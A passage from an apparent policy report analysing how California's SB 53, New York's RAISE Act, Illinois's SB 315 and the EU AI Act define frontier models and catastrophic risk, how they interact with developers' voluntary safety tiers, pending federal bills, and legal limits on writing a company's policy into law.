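California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their definitions. SB 53, as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European figure. The count includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes after the original training run.

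A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only large ones need a safety framework. A startup that has raised billions from investors but had only $400 million in revenue last year can train a model with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations without needing a framework. If its revenue is $600 million this year, it will need one next year for the same model.

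California's compute threshold is a strict rule rather than a presumption. A developer can't escape it by showing that a model is harmless, and state officials can't apply the law to a dangerous model trained with less computation. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and can recommend updates, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

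The states define danger too, but they use the definition to say what developers must plan for. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be involved in one of the listed ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
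- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

California's definition covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that could foreseeably help someone poison 200 people might meet California's definition but not OpenAI's. A company that relied only on its voluntary framework could therefore miss risks that the law covers.

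California excludes the risk from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. A developer therefore can't exclude a risk because a competitor's chatbot provides the same information. This resembles Google DeepMind's baseline of a world without generative AI.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Before the amendments, the act classed a developer as large if it had spent over $100 million on computation for frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments replaced this test with California's revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

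The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California gives them 15 days. *S. 8828* also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. A large developer can't develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with this office and paying a share of its costs.

Illinois followed with its own law in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says its definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two states. The law mainly adds an independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as an annual check of the developer's compliance.

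| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (presumption) | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Over 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Revenue line for the heaviest duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
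| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |

The penalties differ more than the triggers do. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. It would take at least 600 violations in California to reach the European maximum.

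### Where these laws reach developers' tiers

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so the law allows tiers but doesn't require them, and it sets no minimum for where they begin or what safeguards they need. New York's law uses almost the same words, but developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, whereas SB 53 requires them to describe how they "approach" it.

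The tiers get their legal force from the penalty clause. A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can be fined, even if the framework goes well beyond what the state would have required. Suppose a company promises in its framework that a Tier 2 model will have a certain level of security before release. If it then rates a model Tier 2 and releases it without that security, the Attorney General has a straightforward case. If the company had only promised to "consider stronger security", the same release would probably be legal.

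The law constrains companies more when their promises are precise, which gives them a reason to be vague. The duty to publish partly offsets this incentive, because customers and journalists can see when a promise is empty, but only companies that promised something definite can be fined.

Under SB 53, developers can also change the frameworks they must follow. They must review them at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. They don't need approval, and the law sets no standard for the justification. If SB 53 had been in force in May 2025 and had covered Anthropic's policy, the company could still have narrowed its ASL-3 security standard just before applying it, by publishing the new text and its reasons.

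The law also requires a large developer to disclose, at each release, a summary of the assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. This requirement gives the Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI some force, because if a framework sorts models into numbered tiers, "results" can naturally be read to include a model's tier number. OpenAI could answer that a summary can report the findings without the number.

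Illinois will go further when audits begin in 2028. DLA Piper (2026) notes that developers there must comply with their own frameworks, so auditors will presumably have to read each company's tiers and decide whether it followed them. They will then face the wording problems described earlier, such as how many systems count as "many".

The EU's AI Act states the duties for models with systemic risk in general terms, and providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signatories to the code's safety and security chapter agree to define risk tiers for each of the main systemic risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though they can also take account of a model's tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. For risks the code doesn't list, signatories can use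 other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The requirement to define a tier that no current model has reached is the closest any of these regimes comes to regulating how a developer structures its tiers. Because a company can't stop at its current model's level, it always has a further threshold to test for. Developers don't necessarily keep such tiers voluntarily. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer defines safety levels for future models, although it still includes capability thresholds for them.

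The code covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory that changes its framework must record how and why and send the new version to the Commission's AI Office within five business days, but it doesn't need the office's consent. Signing is voluntary, and a breach of the code isn't automatically a breach of the Act, but a company that departs from its own tiers loses an easy way to show that it met the Act's duties.

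### Separate documents for compliance

OpenAI and Anthropic responded to these laws by writing new documents and keeping their old ones. When OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, it described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach, including for internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. The new document incorporates "relevant parts" of the old one. The list of crimes in the new document's definition of loss of control, mentioned earlier, closely follows the list in SB 53.

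Anthropic had done much the same in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework with its own tiers for the risks the law covers, and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. The "Tier 2" range for harmful manipulation in the test of Mythos 5.1 probably comes from the compliance framework, since the Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for manipulation.

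Companies have ordinary reasons to keep the documents they write to comply with the law separate from their voluntary safety policies. The state laws cover smaller disasters than the voluntary policies do, and the EU code covers manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its Preparedness Framework. A company may also be more willing to set itself ambitious goals in a document that can't lead to a fine, since lawyers would cut the most ambitious commitments from a voluntary policy if every sentence created liability.

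The best-known tiers have lost most of their legal force because OpenAI uses a separate document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework for SB 53. If it used the Preparedness Framework, California could ask a court whether the partial pause on GPT-6 Astra satisfied that framework's rule on halting work on Critical models. Instead, the state has to begin with the separate document's numbered tiers and whatever OpenAI attached to them.

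The Attorney General might still argue that the Preparedness Framework counts. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the Preparedness Framework fairly well. OpenAI would reply that the statute requires one framework and that it has published one for that purpose. The penalty clause supports OpenAI's reading by referring to a developer's "own frontier AI framework" in the singular, but a court could reasonably side with either party.

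A second rule gives the voluntary tiers some indirect force. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, whether in the compliance document, a blog post or a system card. If a company falsely announced that a model had the safeguards its voluntary policy requires for the top tier, the state could take action against the company. The rule has an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It also doesn't stop a company from openly dropping a tier.

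### How well computation stands in for danger

The case for a compute threshold is mostly practical. Developers can estimate the computation before training, and others can verify it afterwards. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, adds that training at this scale costs millions of dollars and usually needs specialized hardware, so a high threshold leaves out small companies and university researchers. Computation also corresponds roughly to performance. As developers increase computation, data and model size together, prediction errors fall fairly smoothly.

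Particular abilities can appear abruptly as training compute increases. GPT-3 models could barely do arithmetic until about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, when their performance jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but an attack also either works or doesn't, so the jump may be what matters for a safety law. A FLOP figure doesn't show whether a model can design a pathogen.

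The figure depends on what the developer includes. The same article notes that no standard method exists and that estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Suppose that run takes 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and reinforcement learning takes another 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The usual estimate would put the model below California's threshold, but the statute also counts reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> and puts the model over it. The EU also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which California's text doesn't mention.

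Fixed computation thresholds go out of date in two directions. The article cites research suggesting that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training computation every nine months. At that rate, performance that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today will take a tenth as much in about 30 months (9 × log<sub>2</sub> 10 ≈ 30), and a model that good will no longer be covered in the three states. Meanwhile, the computation used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year until at least 2024. If the largest training run keeps growing fourfold a year, then two years after it reaches a threshold, a model trained with exactly the threshold amount will have used one sixteenth as much computation as the largest.

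Maldonado reports that the first model over 10<sup>26</sup> was Grok 3, in February 2025, and that Epoch AI, a research institute, projects roughly 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. On that projection, models in a category meant for a few exceptional ones would become common. The number of companies that must have a framework should grow more slowly, since one company can train many models and the revenue threshold excludes some companies.

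Compute thresholds can also miss distilled models. Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and then uses its answers to train a smaller one with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The smaller model may inherit much of what made the large one dangerous. SB 53 counts the original training when a developer fine-tunes an existing model, but distillation produces a new model, so the smaller one apparently falls below the law's threshold. The EU's lower threshold would cover it. The first version of New York's law might have too, since it covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computation, according to JD Supra. The March 2026 amendments removed that provision.

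Training computation is also a poor measure of reasoning models. They get better answers by working longer on each question, and a count of training computation leaves out that work. Two models with identical training can perform very differently if one gets ten seconds for a problem and the other an hour. California's count includes the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, so the problem is smaller there than it would be under a count of pre-training alone.

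Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that a threshold should only select models for closer examination. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls it a filter and says it should be combined with a way of updating the number. This is a good defense where crossing the threshold leads to tests and reports, because the developer of a harmless model only has to do some paperwork. Maldonado considers even this a burden on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. But the defense doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody examines.

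Maldonado proposes that Congress ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, for a definition based on dangerous capabilities and a process for updating it. This definition would fit the laws' purpose better, but it would also depend on the tests described in the last section, which have problems with elicitation and saturated benchmarks. California's annual review may favor computation instead, because the Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. A computation threshold meets both criteria much better than a capability threshold does.

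### Two earlier attempts at a capability trigger

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes how American officials have previously tried to write capability into a legal definition. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered models that performed at a high level on tasks posing serious risks to security, such as substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets. These examples closely resemble a developer's tiers. The order covered models with dangerous abilities regardless of how well their safeguards worked.

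In practice, a compute threshold determined who had to report, not the wording. The order told the Commerce Department to write technical conditions, and until it did, the threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047, which preceded SB 53, included a capability test. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and any model that developers could reasonably expect to match the performance of a 2024 model of that size on common benchmarks. The second condition would have extended the bill to more efficient models as algorithms improved. After objections that the bill would hold back innovation, legislators replaced that condition with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which would have narrowed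 the bill's coverage as computing got cheaper. The governor vetoed the bill.

### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor. By December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

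| Scheme | What brings a model in | Who tests or decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House review (operating, voluntary) | Designation as a "covered frontier model" | The director of the National Security Agency, using classified tests | Government review of models whose developers take part |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Development of advanced models, with duties in the July version varying by the developer's size | Independent verification organizations, under a federal regulator | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |
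| MONITOR Act | The planned release of an advanced model | Independent verification organizations and the regulator | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The planned use of a frontier model, inside or outside the company | Government evaluators inside the company, and the Commerce Secretary | Binding standards, a power to block release, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

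The White House scheme may be less voluntary than it looks. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval system in effect formalizes what the Trump administration already does. They also report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties, such as risk-management frameworks, audits and incident reports, that increase with the developer's size. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte. The bill's tiers, at least in the July version, classify companies, so they have little in common with OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's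 tiers.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which *Politico* published in October after a leak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. If so, the law would protect a developer's decision about its own model more than it does today. Hashim is a committed critic of the draft, but other AI safety advocates have attacked it too.

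In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). But none of December's three proposals would override stronger state laws. If one of them passed, the same model could therefore subject a company to federal duties based on a government test and state duties based on the company's own framework.

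The proposals differ most in how much they leave to the companies. In September, a coalition organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate to have the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would do this. Its sponsors, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released an outline in November and also promised civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

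They also differ in timing. Under the MONITOR Act, a company needs approval before release, but it may have used the model internally for months by then. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August 2026 applied to work inside the company, weeks before any customer had access. The SAFE AI Act would also require government tests before internal use, so it would come closer to covering that period.

The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that deals directly with AI systems that speed up AI research. CAISI could require a company to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or within limits on the inputs to development. A limit on inputs such as computing power would be fairly easy to check. A limit on capability growth would need an agreed measure of progress, and Anthropic had to rewrite its own threshold for this twice in 2026.

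Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the testing system would start in September 2028. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first announcing that the model might be Critical.

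## Ways a law could refer to a developer's tier

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that developers' frameworks have already served as a foundation for the AI laws in California, New York and the EU, but none of those laws adopts a particular company's tier. A legislature that wanted to adopt one could write the reference in at least six ways, which would give different results once the company revised its policy.

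Suppose a legislature had passed a law in June 2025 that attached security duties to ASL-3. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was then a few weeks old. ASL-3 was a set of safeguards, so the law would also have had to use the thresholds that triggered those safeguards. One was AI R&D-4, which a model reached if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. Anthropic dropped that threshold in February 2026.

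In a hypothetical example set in March 2026, Anthropic and a rival large developer that has never used ASLs each finish a model that can do such a researcher's job. Neither model has doubled the pace of AI progress, and neither is much help with weapons. The example uses the real changes to the policy.

| Option | Sample clause | Anthropic's model | The rival's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the wording | "A developer shall protect from theft by non-state attackers any model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher." | Security duty | Same duty |
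| Refer to a dated version | "A developer shall apply the ASL-3 Security Standard in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to any model for which that version requires it." | Security duty | Same duty |
| Refer to the current version | "A developer shall apply the ASL-3 Security Standard in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as amended, to any model for which the policy requires it." | No duty since February | No duty since February |
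| Enforce each company's promises | "A large developer shall publish a safety framework and comply with it." | Whatever its framework promises in March | Whatever its own framework promises |
| Define common tiers | "The regulator shall define capability tiers, set security duties for each, and publish a table matching developers' tiers to them." | Security duty, if a common tier covers such models | Same duty |
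| Presume from a declaration | "If a developer declares that a model needs ASL-3 or equivalent protection, the security duties apply unless it proves that the model lacks the relevant capabilities." | No duty without a declaration | No duty without a declaration |

### Copying the wording

If legislators copy a tier's wording into a statute, Anthropic can later rewrite its policy without changing the law. But they have to decide which words to copy, and version 2.2 of the policy states its weapons threshold in two ways. In the summary table, a model reaches the threshold if it significantly helps people "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, while in the appendix it only has to help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. A model that helps somebody grow a pathogen but not spread it meets the appendix's definition but probably not the table's.

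Having two wordings hardly matters inside Anthropic, because its policy lets the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer settle any unintended ambiguity. A court would have to choose between the wordings itself.

The research threshold would be awkward to apply to the rival, which doesn't know exactly what junior researchers at Anthropic do. The sample clause leaves out "at Anthropic" for this reason. Without those words, though, each company would presumably compare its model with its own junior staff, and the company with the most demanding junior jobs would reach the threshold last.

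A junior researcher's job will also change as AI improves. If models take over routine coding, junior researchers will spend their time on whatever the models can't do yet. A model could then do everything a junior researcher did in 2025 and still not automate the job as it exists in 2028. Legislators could avoid this by specifying the job as of June 2025, though someone would have to write down what it involved.

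### Referring to a dated version

A static reference adopts one dated version of an outside document. It gives the same result as copying in March 2026 and takes less drafting, because the definitions come with the document. But the law also adopts the rest of the document. Version 2.2 has Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model is safely below a threshold, so the law, read literally, would have them decide about the rival's model too.

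In the same document, Anthropic says it expects ASL-3 security to require "roughly 5-10% of employees" to work on security and related tasks. For a company with 3,000 employees, that would be 150 to 300 people. A court would have to decide whether Anthropic's expectation had become a legal minimum for every developer.

A law that adopted Anthropic's whole policy by reference would include a footnote saying that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the danger would then be small. This is a candid warning in a voluntary policy, but in a statute it would be an exemption that two careless companies could each claim by pointing to the other. A sensible drafter would adopt only the thresholds and the security standard, which is not very different from copying them into the statute.

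A law that refers to a dated version of a standard also keeps that version's assessment of the threat. The ASL-3 standard doesn't require protection against about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new kinds of attack. That assessment may have been fair in May 2025, but it looks less reliable now that AI models can find and exploit unknown flaws by themselves. The law would keep the exclusion until legislators amended it.

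### Referring to the current version

A dynamic reference adopts an outside document along with any later changes its author makes, so the law stays up to date with the company's policy. In the hypothetical, though, Anthropic's board ended a legal duty for both Anthropic and the rival when it approved a new company policy in February 2026.

The board could equally have made the duty stricter, and the rival might have had no time to prepare. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect. Under version 3.4, the newest on its website in early December 2026, the company can publish them the day they take effect.

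A dynamic reference also depends on the developer continuing to use the term. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic still plans to maintain its "ASL-3 protections" for models that help with known weapons, but warns that "specifics may change". A court could still interpret a law that refers to ASL-3 for those models. For automated research, the policy no longer requires ASL-3, so the law would refer to a requirement that doesn't exist.

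Companies would probably write their safety policies differently if each edit changed the law. Anthropic revised its policy in April 2026 partly because readers had pointed out an ambiguity. If the revision had also changed its competitors' legal duties, Anthropic might have delayed it until its own lawyers, and perhaps its competitors' lawyers, had reviewed it.

### Enforcing each company's promises

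California's law holds each developer to its own framework. This avoids making one company's document binding on another, but it gives the weakest guarantee that similar models will get similar protection. If a developer's framework has no tier for automated research, that developer owes no security duty for its model, however capable the model is.

Anthropic's revision would release it from the old promise, although it would remain liable for any earlier breach. A legislature could delay the effect of such revisions by holding a company to the framework in force when it began training a model. If Anthropic had started training in December 2025, version 2.2 would still apply to the model it finished in March. The company could change its tiers for future models but couldn't escape a tier that its current model was about to reach.

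### Defining common tiers

A regulator could write its own tiers and attach the duties to those, with a table matching them to companies' tiers so that a company could reuse the tests it already runs. Under this approach, when Anthropic dropped its threshold, one entry in the table would have become blank but the duty would have stayed. If the statute instead attached duties to the matching company tiers, a blank entry would remove the duty.

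Filling in the table would be hard because companies' thresholds only partly overlap. As the earlier comparison showed, a model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology without being able to replace a rare specialist, which Anthropic's threshold for new weapons requires. If the regulator treated these two thresholds as equivalent, some models would still cross only one of them.

The regulator would also have to keep up with changes to developers' policies. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* estimates that an American agency takes from several months to several years to change a rule by publishing a proposal and considering comments. White House review of the most significant rules typically adds several months. Anthropic published five versions of its policy within 134 days in 2026, so a matching table made this way would usually be out of date.

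The same article describes American export controls on supercomputers, which used a threshold in millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so the government had to raise the threshold repeatedly in the 1990s. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best". Agencies can issue rules faster if they have good cause to skip the usual steps. In October 2023, for example, the Commerce Department waived the normal 30-day wait for a rule on selling advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the process by statute.

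### Treating a declaration as a presumption

Under this option, a company's own declaration creates a rebuttable presumption, as training computation does in the EU. In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 without concluding that the model had crossed a threshold. The sample clause would cover that decision because it refers to the protection a model needs, whereas a clause about models that a developer "declares to have crossed a threshold" would not. Anthropic applied ASL-3 because it couldn't show that Opus 4 was below the threshold, so it could hardly have rebutted the presumption.

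However, a developer can avoid the presumption by declaring nothing. In the hypothetical, Anthropic no longer has a tier for its March 2026 model to reach, and the rival never had one. If declarations brought expensive duties, other companies might also stop making them, and the public would lose information it now gets free.

The law could require every large developer to determine whether each new model reaches the tier, and treat "we cannot rule it out" as a declaration that it does. Without these rules, a presumption based on the developer's declaration works best when added to another trigger, such as training computation, that doesn't depend on what the company chooses to announce.

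### Limits in American law

American agencies often make private technical standards binding by naming them in a regulation, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits this to the edition that the Director of the Federal Register has approved, and states, "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." The agency must give the publication's title, date and edition, according to the eCFR, the code's continuously updated online version. Counsel Stack's *How does an agency change or remove an approved incorporation?* (2022) explains that the agency must publish a notice to adopt a change. A federal agency could therefore adopt version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy but not "the policy as amended". These rules apply to agencies' regulations, so they don't stop Congress from writing a dynamic reference into a statute.

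An agency must also ensure that the text is reasonably available to the people it affects. In *Incorporation by Reference* (2014), the Office of the Federal Register required agencies to summarize the text and explain how they had made it available. Some commenters wanted every incorporated standard to be free online, and one warned of "secret law". The office refused to require this, partly because doing so could discourage agencies from using private standards that their publishers sell.

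The problem with AI tiers would be secrecy rather than price. Anthropic said in version 2.2 of its safety policy that it was unsure how to choose a specific weapons threshold, but that it kept a list of capabilities that would make it strengthen its safeguards. It considered the list sensitive and planned to share it with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. If a law adopted this threshold, a rival bound by it might be unable to read its most precise part. Publishing the list, however, could help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. A regulator could show the list to developers in confidence, but the public would still not know what the law required.

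A second limit is the private nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional rule that a law may not let private parties govern. In the leading case, *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry. In *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), the Court recalled that it had called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers' interests were often opposed to those of the companies they regulated.

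Congress then rewrote the scheme so that boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a government agency approved, rejected or changed them. The Court upheld the new scheme in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the agency.

The 2025 case was about a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. A private nonprofit company projects the fund's costs and adds up telecom carriers' estimates of their revenue. These figures determine what share of revenue each carrier must pay, which was 25.2% in early 2022. The challengers argued that the Federal Communications Commission had given the company power to set the charge. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, because the commission reviews the figures, can revise them, and makes the final decision. The challengers also complained that the commission approved the figures almost automatically.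 The Court said it was enough that the figures couldn't take effect without the commission's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

A statute that required every developer to follow whichever version of Anthropic's policy was current would closely resemble the law in *Carter Coal*, because Anthropic would be making rules for its competitors. If an agency had to approve each new version, the statute would be much closer to the one in *Sunshine Anthracite*, even if the agency nearly always approved. A static reference raises little difficulty, because the legislature or agency has adopted a text it can read. A law like California's also raises little difficulty, because each company writes rules only for itself.

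The doctrine may not last in its present form. According to the law firm Venable (2025), Justice Jackson doubted in a separate opinion whether it was viable. State legislatures must comply with their own constitutions, and courts in many states have rejected laws that automatically adopt future versions of private codes. *Carter Coal* also relied on the federal guarantee of due process, and an equivalent guarantee binds the states.

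Common tiers instead raise the question of how much Congress can leave to an agency. Congress must give the agency an intelligible principle to follow, and the 2025 decision suggests that the principle can allow for new technology. The statute in that case told the commission to fund an "evolving level" of service, and the Supreme Court observed that a law promising a landline in every home would have become obsolete long ago. But Congress had limited the commission to essential, widely used and affordable services. An AI statute could similarly fix the kinds of harm that count and let a regulator update the tiers.

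A law that relies on an agency to define a term such as "frontier model" should explicitly give the agency that authority. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates this with a 2010 Department of Energy rule that counted motors of up to three horsepower as "small electric motors". Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors over one horsepower were too powerful to be small. The court deferred to the department in 2011, but a court today would be more likely to decide for itself what "small" means. An agency that defined "frontier model" without clear authority could face a similar challenge over the meaning of "frontier".

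Finally, the Constitution requires fair notice, meaning people must be able to find out what the law requires before the government punishes them. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings that two networks had broken decency rules, because the commission had begun treating isolated swear words and brief nudity as violations only after the broadcasts. Between February and April 2026, Anthropic's threshold for automated research could be read in two ways. A rival penalized under the stricter reading would have a good argument that it lacked fair notice. Anthropic would have a weaker argument because it wrote the threshold.

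### Limits in EU law

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU legislature to delegate to the European Commission the power to supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power, and the essential parts must stay in the law itself. The Commission's power to change the AI Act's computation threshold is delegated this way. Article 290 doesn't provide for delegating such a power to a company.

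The Court of Justice considered delegation to private bodies in *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, had let bodies set up under Belgian private law run a levy on scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged what it was told to pay. The court held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it could strictly review, and not wide discretion, which would shift responsibility for policy choices to someone else.

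The court has since become more flexible about public agencies. In 2014 it upheld the EU securities regulator's power to restrict short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in emergencies, because the law set precise conditions for using the power and courts could review the regulator's decisions. Neither safeguard applies to a company that can rewrite its own tier for any reason. An EU law that adopted Anthropic's policy along with any later amendments would therefore probably be invalid, particularly if the tier determined which developers had duties, since who has duties is arguably an essential part of the law.

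A dated reference would be safer, but developers would need access to the text. In a 2022 case about standard tests for cigarette emissions, the court held that a technical standard not published in the EU's *Official Journal* couldn't bind the general public, though it could bind companies able to obtain the official version. A published policy like version 2.2 should be easy to obtain, apart from the unpublished list.

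### Credit ratings in American financial rules

Financial regulators have long given legal effect to private judgements of risk, and their experience suggests what might go wrong with AI tiers. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale that normally runs down from AAA. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began letting brokers hold less capital against bonds with high ratings from recognized agencies. Rules for banks, money-market funds and others came to rely on ratings too. These were dynamic references, so when an agency changed a bond's rating, its legal treatment changed too.

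The companies issuing the bonds usually paid for the ratings, so an agency that was too strict could lose business to a more generous one. The law added to the demand for high ratings, because many investors could buy certain bonds only if the bonds were highly rated. In 2006, Moody's gave its top rating, AAA, to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA that year.

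Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It found that inaccurate ratings of complex securities had contributed significantly to banks and investors mismanaging risk. Section 939A gave federal agencies a year to review every regulation that relied on credit ratings. They then had to replace the references with their own standards of creditworthiness. The Securities and Exchange Commission was still removing ratings from one of its rules in 2023.

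The substitutes had drawbacks too. Under a 2012 rule for national banks, a security counts as "investment grade" if the issuer has an adequate capacity to meet its commitments. The bank has to judge this itself, and its examiners can disagree. The regulator had replaced a clear threshold set by rating agencies, which had conflicts of interest, with a vaguer one that banks apply to their own investments.

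The EU kept ratings in its bank rules and took an approach closer to common tiers. Its regulators sort each agency's grades into six "credit quality steps", which determine how much capital a bank needs. One major agency's AAA and AA long-term company ratings, for example, both belong to step 1. Regulators can sort grades this way because they can compare how often borrowers with each grade have defaulted. No similar record exists for AI tiers, and building one would require enough disasters to compare them.

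An AI developer has a more direct conflict of interest than a rating agency, because it grades its own model and pays for the safeguards that a high grade requires. But a wrong tier mostly affects one developer's duties, while a bad rating could mislead thousands of investors at once. A wrong tier would have wider effects if the law made one developer's determinations binding on others, or if insurers and customers began to rely on them.

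### Banks' own risk models

Banks offer a closer comparison because, like AI developers, they assess themselves. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards that countries write into their own law. A bank must hold capital in proportion to its risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. Since the 2004 standards, known as Basel II, large banks have been able to estimate the risk of their loans with their own models if a supervisor approves.

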